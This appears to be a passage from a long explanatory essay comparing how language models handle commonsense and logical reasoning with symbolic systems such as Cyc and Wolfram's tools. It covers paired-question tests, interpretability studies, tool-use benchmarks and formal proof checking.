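Other tests check whether a model gets the right answer for the right reason. In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive there to wash my car? You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five got this right every time. But it points out that a model may answer "drive" just because it favours driving. You can check by asking the same model about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car.

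They built 100 pairs of questions on this principle. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the hidden obstacle, since a couch is too heavy to carry, and so reverses the sensible choice. Their score, which they call selectivity, is

*S* = *p*(cautious choice when the obstacle is there) − *p*(cautious choice when it is gone)

where *p* is the proportion of answers, and the cautious choice is the one that allows for the obstacle. A model that always makes the cautious choice scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it gets every question with an obstacle right. Claude Opus 4.6 was perfect on those questions, but still made the cautious choice 18 per cent of the time when there was no obstacle, which gave it 0.82. The human raters scored 0.87. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat them, with 0.88, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues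 kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. The ten models are also older than the ones that led SimpleBench that September.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether a good score on a commonsense test predicts good performance on related tasks. They compared 23 models with freely available weights, all from older families. The scores helped predict how well a model could track somebody's false belief or judge whether a sequence of physical events was plausible, but they were poor predictors of whether it could recognise sarcasm. "Common sense" seems to cover several abilities, and a model may have some but not others, so a high score on SimpleBench doesn't show whether a model has them all.

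### What happens inside a model

If a model had something like a Cyc rule that the car must be at the car wash, the distance wouldn't affect its answer. Li and colleagues tested this on seven models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly each model favoured walking or driving. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

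In every model, the two curves had much the same shape. Each model favoured walking when the place was close and driving when it was far, and mentioning the car wash shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models switched to driving only once the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose driving at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. So a short enough distance could outweigh the need to have the car there. This looks much more like weighing up associations than following a rule. However, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

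Language models' reasoning looks more rule-based when the prompt states the facts and the logic. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied four fairly small models (two sizes of Qwen3, one Llama 3.1 and one Mistral). In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, and C is defined as "not A, or not B". C is true because B is false. The researchers then made B true as well, which makes C false.

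They ran a model on both versions, saved its internal activity from the first run, and copied small parts of it into the second. If copying a part pushed the answer back towards "true", that part carried information that mattered to the answer. They also blanked out the facts, the formula or the final question at each of the model's layers, the successive stages of its processing, to see where the model needed each of them.

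The facts mattered mostly in the early layers, the formula in the middle ones and the question in the late ones. This order held in all four models, even when the formula came before the facts in the prompt. Some attention heads, components that move information between words, looked up each variable's truth value. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Hong and colleagues (2024), which traced how Mistral and Gemma 2 solve simple if-then problems. It found heads that locate the relevant rule, move information, process it and choose the answer.

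This looks more like an organised procedure for working out a formula than recall of a familiar phrase. But the three kinds of head that Chen and colleagues identify mark boundaries, pass information along and look up facts. None of them applies "or" or "not", so the study gives better evidence of where in the model the computation happens than of what rule the model applies.

The procedure was also unreliable. Qwen3-8B got 87 per cent of the problems right when the facts came first but only 74 per cent when the formula did, although the order does not change the correct answer. Llama got 64 per cent right with the facts first, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The tracing covers only problems that a model got right in both versions, so it does not explain the failures.

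Both studies of logic supplied the facts and rules in the prompt. They support Wolfram's claim that models picked up some logic, but they don't show how a model stores the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

### How far Wolfram's argument goes

Wolfram is right about behaviour. The best models now answer many commonsense questions about as well as people do, and nobody wrote commonsense rules for the models. Human labour still went into them, but it was very different from writing axioms by hand. People with common sense wrote the training text, and OpenAI had people rate ChatGPT's answers and used the ratings to adjust it.

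Good answers alone can't establish Wolfram's further claim that common sense doesn't need structured logic, because very different mechanisms can produce the same answer. The car-wash curves support the claim, while the traced formulas count somewhat against it. Neither comes from the strongest models of late 2026, so his suggestion that the models may resemble Cyc internally remains open.

The essay also came before models trained to reason at length, such as o1, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In February 2023 Wolfram had trained a small network to balance brackets. After about ten million examples, it still gave a 15 per cent chance to a closing bracket that had nothing to close, and it failed on long sequences. He expected ChatGPT to fail at sophisticated formal logic for the same reason. The network passes information forward once for each token (a word or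 part of a word) and never loops back, "except by virtue of generating new tokens". That exception turned out to be important, because a model that writes out its steps can use each one in the next. His prediction was reasonable for ChatGPT at the time, but it doesn't carry over to later reasoning models.

It is less clear that their common sense improved because of the extra training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is listed on SimpleBench at 46.4 per cent with extended reasoning and 44.9 per cent without it. The difference may be small because ordinary models also get an instruction to think step by step in the test's standard prompt. Either way, when a model writes out its steps, some of the structure that Wolfram thought unnecessary may return as English sentences.

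Those sentences are not an audit trail like Cyc's. A language model's explanation can read like one, but Chen and colleagues cite several studies showing that it need not match the computation behind the answer. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right advice about the car wash, but it wasn't relying on a firm rule. Li and colleagues had to test it at 14 distances to find that out, whereas an ontologist could have looked up whether Cyc contained the rule.

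## How should language models and symbolic systems be combined?

Lenat last emailed Wolfram on 10 January 2023. As Wolfram recalls, Lenat thought it was great that Wolfram was talking about connecting his technology to ChatGPT. But Lenat found it "increasingly worrisome that these models train on CONVINCINGNESS rather than CORRECTNESS", and gave an example of ChatGPT getting a math word problem wrong.

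The day before, Wolfram had published a collection of such mistakes in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*. ChatGPT gave the wrong distance from Chicago to Tokyo and the wrong value for 3⁷³, which has 35 digits. It got the integral of *x*² cos 2*x* wrong and then gave a plausible explanation of its steps. It cited a relevant source for its figures on livestock in Turkey, but the figures were basically made up.

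In his essay on Lenat, Wolfram argues that a language model should call computational language as a tool for serious computation. He writes that a model may manage basic logic but "doesn't stand a chance" where people have needed formal tools.

He also has a theoretical reason for thinking that bigger networks won't fix this. Some processes are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome much faster than by running every step, so a network has no shortcut to learn. But Wolfram's software has no shortcut either. A language model can also run every step by writing out its working at length or by writing and running a program, though perhaps slowly and with mistakes.

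### One tool call, step by step

In a tool call, a language model sends a request to another program and then uses the result. In March 2023, OpenAI and Wolfram's company connected ChatGPT to Wolfram|Alpha and the Wolfram Language through a plug-in. In *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*, Wolfram (2023) explains what happens when a user types "How far is it from Tokyo to Chicago?"

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise when the plug-in might help. Instead of answering straight away, ChatGPT writes a query in English, which the plug-in passes to Wolfram|Alpha. Wolfram|Alpha translates the query into Wolfram Language, looks up the coordinates of the two cities and computes the distance. If the Earth were a perfect sphere of radius *R*, the formula would be

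*d* = *R* arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes and Δλ is the difference in longitude. Tokyo is at 35.7° north and Chicago at 41.9° north, with 132.7° of longitude between them, so the distance comes to about 10,100 kilometres. Wolfram|Alpha returns its result as text. This text becomes part of ChatGPT's prompt, and ChatGPT writes its reply from there. The user can open a box to see the query and the response.

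For more complicated requests, ChatGPT can write code in Wolfram Language. The code has to be exactly right, and if it produces errors, ChatGPT can revise it and try again. ChatGPT sometimes did not follow the instructions Wolfram's team gave it, even those written in capital letters. A query about the size of Mercury at first returned a result for the wrong Mercury. Wolfram advised users who wanted to be sure of an answer to check what ChatGPT had sent and received.

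Wolfram also found ChatGPT pretty good at turning a "woolly" word problem into a clear mathematical question for the plug-in to solve. He had wanted Cyc to do this with the problem about Mary's marbles.

### Cyc as a checker

Lenat and Marcus mention the Wolfram plug-in only in passing in the paper they finished that July. Their own plan gave the symbolic system a much larger role.

"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI," a 2023 paper by Lenat and Gary Marcus, proposed using Cyc to catch false claims. A chatbot's statement would be suspect if no logical argument supported it. Cyc's conclusions could also be checked against human writing, and those that matched almost nothing there would be suspect too. Cyc could also supply training data. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, but Cyc could derive millions of such statements for future models to learn from. This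 seems less necessary now that models have picked up so much common sense from ordinary text. During a conversation, Cyc could work out what followed from the last few statements and pass its conclusions to the model.

Cyc would also provide explanations, and Lenat and Marcus gave the example of a project by Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic. The project worked with very noisy statistical links between small mutations in patients' DNA and their diseases. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each link. For example, a mutation might sit next to a gene whose protein speeds up some reaction, and ten steps later the patient has early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually predicted intermediate effects, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which the researchers could look for in the patient database. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of the chains the data supported.

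Much of this plan required translating English into CycL, which Cyc had never done well. Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models could help. They asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain date. The result amazed the Cyc team at first because it looked almost right. But it described the date as touching the blue object, and it included no term for "you". Several predicates, the terms that relate things, had the wrong names or took the wrong number and type of arguments.

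Lenat and Marcus thought such a draft might still be useful, because repairing it might be easier for Cyc than translating the English from scratch. They also suggested a way to improve the drafts. Cyc could already turn its own CycL statements into passable English. A model could translate that English back into CycL, with Cyc's original statement as the correct answer. They give no results.

Errors in translation matter even more if Cyc is checking a chatbot's claims, because Cyc might approve a statement that the chatbot never made.

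The two plans deal with different failures. Wolfram's plug-in computes answers that the model can't work out, but the model has to call it, so any mistake the model makes without doing so goes uncorrected. Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to audit the model's claims and supply the reasoning behind them, which is closer to the worry in Lenat's email. Wolfram had tried something similar in January 2023, when he got ChatGPT to list facts to check in its answer about Turkish livestock and then gave it Wolfram|Alpha's data. This works well for correcting figures, but it wouldn't catch a bad argument based on correct figures.

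### Contracts, ethics and "you should eat a banana"

Wolfram had an older idea that was much closer to Cyc. *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016) proposed a "symbolic discourse language", which would extend the Wolfram Language to everyday statements. In his example, "you should eat a banana", the Wolfram Language could already represent the banana but had no meaningful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat".

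To add "eat", a designer would choose one standard meaning, such as a person or animal taking in food, and ignore uses like "this function eats its arguments". The verb would work like a function, with slots for who eats and what they eat. "You" would be a variable, filled in with a particular person. The result would lose the nuance of English, but a computer could draw conclusions from it.

Wolfram mainly wanted this language for contracts. A contract states some facts and specifies what should happen under certain conditions, much like a program. If it were written in symbolic form, a computer could simulate it under many different conditions, or try to work out whether it could ever lead to a particular outcome. No procedure can settle every question of that kind, but Wolfram expected most practical ones to be manageable. For conditions that need judgement, such as whether a piece of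 fruit counts as "Fancy Grade", he suggested that the two sides could agree to accept the verdict of a neural network trained on examples. His 2016 plan therefore already combined explicit rules with machine learning.

Wolfram thought people would have to build the core of the language using their own judgement, because machine learning offered no alternative. Lenat had taken the same view of common sense, and CycL could already express many everyday actions and beliefs. Wolfram called Cyc one of the very few large attempts at anything similar. In 2023 he regretted never having sent Lenat the essay, since it might have finally led them to connect their systems. By then he had a team working on the language.

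The essay also applies the idea to AI. If you tell an AI to get some cookies from the store, you presumably don't want it to steal them, so it needs a code of conduct as well as an instruction. Wolfram thought a symbolic language could express such a code, or even a "constitution" for AIs, but people would still have to decide what it should contain. For example, if the aim is to make people happy, they must choose whether to maximise the average person's happiness or the median person's, and mathematics can't settle that choice. Wolfram expected there to be several constitutions, and he thought any set of rules would have unintended consequences.

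In their list of what a trustworthy AI needs, Lenat and Marcus similarly demand that its current ethical rules be "explicitly known and inspectable by everyone it is affecting". They accept that the rules will sometimes conflict, as when a doctor hurts a patient to reset a dislocated shoulder, and will vary with context and change over time. They think the right to inspect the rules is one of the few things that should never change.

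AI companies now publish documents that partly meet this demand. Lawfare describes these "AI constitutions", which include Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, as long documents written mainly by the companies' employees. Anyone can read them, but they are prose, and reading them doesn't show whether a model follows them. Lenat and Marcus wanted rules that the system would reason from, so that a user could trace a decision to a particular rule. That would be an advantage, although someone would still have to judge whether a given act counted as harm.

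### Wolfram's tools in tests

On 23 February 2026 Wolfram launched a broader successor to the plug-in, which he announced in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*. He argues that general-purpose language models need an equally general tool for computation and precise knowledge. He calls the method "computation-augmented generation". The more familiar retrieval-augmented generation adds passages from existing documents to a model's prompt, whereas Wolfram's method computes new material when the model needs it. Customers can connect the tool to their own AI system, use a ready-made combination of model and tool, or build individual components into a larger product.

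Wolfram's company sells these services, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that models need them. On its product page, the company promises "Accurate computed results, not hallucinations". Another company page, written partly for AI agents choosing a tool, lists multistep calculations and symbolic mathematics among the things language models can't do reliably. His launch announcement gives no test results.

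In the summer of 2023, Davis and Aaronson (2023) independently tested the original plug-in for *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*. They wrote 105 science and mathematics problems and gave them to GPT-4, first with the Wolfram plug-in and then with Code Interpreter, an OpenAI plug-in that let the model write and run programs in Python, a general-purpose programming language. Across all three problem sets, counting partial credit, GPT-4 scored about 53 with the Wolfram plug-in and 58 with Code Interpreter. Davis and Aaronson (the latter on leave at OpenAI) thought the test too small to show that either plug-in was better. They were confident that both beat GPT-4 alone, but had hardly tested it without a plug-in.

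The failures are more informative than the scores. GPT-4 called Wolfram|Alpha 40 times to get the date of the Hundred Years' War, then stopped trying, although it could give the date without any plug-in. In another problem, Wolfram|Alpha returned an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator and a 1,522-digit denominator. GPT-4 couldn't estimate its value and didn't request a decimal. Once it sent Wolfram|Alpha the formula *F* = *ma* and got back *ma*. These are failures of translation between the two systems, much like the flawed CycL.

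Davis and Aaronson also describe a larger study by Wang and colleagues, in which prompting GPT models to write Wolfram code lowered their scores. The study didn't use the official plug-in, which may explain the different result.

OpenAI dropped plug-ins in April 2024. That autumn, a follow-up paper, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), gave the same problems to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, without Wolfram|Alpha. O1-preview got 48 of the 53 "calculation-free" problems right, while GPT-4 had got 31 with Wolfram and 34 with Python. On 20 numerical problems chosen for their interest, o1-preview got 18 right and the earlier systems about 14 each. The problems and answers had been online for a year, so some may have been in o1-preview's training data. Still, the better model probably made more difference than the choice of plug-in.

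Wolfram|Alpha did much better in a test that needed exact reference data. *Physics Supernova* (2025) describes a physics system running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ten specialist questions, the system got three answers right to three digits by itself and nine with Wolfram|Alpha. When asked for the energy of a particular X-ray from copper, it gave the correct answer of 8.0478 kiloelectronvolts with Wolfram|Alpha and 8.0463 without it. However, the researchers had chosen questions that suited Wolfram|Alpha and didn't try a web search or Python instead.

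In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) ran a larger test on newer models, using SageMath, a free rival to Wolfram's software for symbolic and numerical mathematics. They gave 15 AI systems 133 research-level problems, with and without SageMath. All 15 did better with it, by 9.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 scored highest both without SageMath (67.7 per cent) and with it (75.2 per cent). Qwen 3.7-Max improved most, from 42.1 to 69.9 per cent, but it also produced about 99 times as much text per problem, so some of its gain may have come from doing more work rather than from SageMath. Kimi 2.7 gained only 1.5 points despite making 1,421 tool calls, largely because it used the tool badly.

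These results support Wolfram's advice to give models a tool, but they don't show that the tool should be his. Tests comparing his current product with ordinary Python are hard to find.

### Calculation and proof

The same results also count against Wolfram's claim that models "don't stand a chance". Snopov and Magai picked problems where mathematical software could help, and the best model still solved two thirds of them without it. But each problem had a fairly compact answer, either a number or a formula. Wolfram's claim is more convincing for very long exact calculations.

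A model that gets each step of a calculation right 99.99 per cent of the time, and never checks its work, would complete 10,000 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time, and a million steps practically never. An ordinary program can do a million steps of arithmetic in well under a second. Models now routinely use such programs. As *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) explains, the model writes Python code and a standard interpreter runs it. The calculation is then reliable, but the code may still be wrong, since the model can write code for the wrong problem or call a function that doesn't exist.

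A short proof can still take mathematicians decades to find, so the hard part is often finding an idea rather than doing a long calculation. AI has become much better at finding proofs since Wolfram wrote his essay. Snopov and Magai mention formally verified solutions at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also mention that by mid-2026 AI systems had resolved several open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, including the unit-distance conjecture.

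*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled a problem open for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space *H* maps some closed subspace, other than {0} and *H* itself, into itself. These operators are roughly an infinite-dimensional version of matrices acting on vectors.

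*T*(*M*) ⊆ *M*

For complex matrices of size two or more, the answer is yes. Every such matrix has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and the multiples of that vector form a suitable *M*. In infinite dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvectors. The shift, which turns the sequence (*x*₁, *x*₂, ...) into (0, *x*₁, *x*₂, ...), has none, but the sequences that start with 0 still form an invariant subspace. Claude's paper proves that the general answer is no by constructing an operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space that has no such subspace.

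According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers. These programs test whether each step of a proof follows by explicit logical rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

Formal logic is therefore back in use, in something like the role Lenat and Marcus wanted for Cyc. A language model produces an argument and a symbolic system checks it. The checker avoids the open-ended search that Cyc's general theorem prover failed at, because it only has to verify the reasoning it is given, which is usually far easier than finding it.

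The method works well in mathematics because the definitions are exact and a valid proof has no exceptions. Cyc's rules were only usually true, so an argument could pass every check and still have a false conclusion. People also have to make sure that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. This is feasible for the invariant subspace problem, which has a short and precise statement, but much harder for a claim about whether a patient is at risk or a contract is fair. According to *Physics Supernova*, even physics had no reliable equivalent in September 2025, because no program could dependably check whether a problem in ordinary language had been turned into the right formulas.
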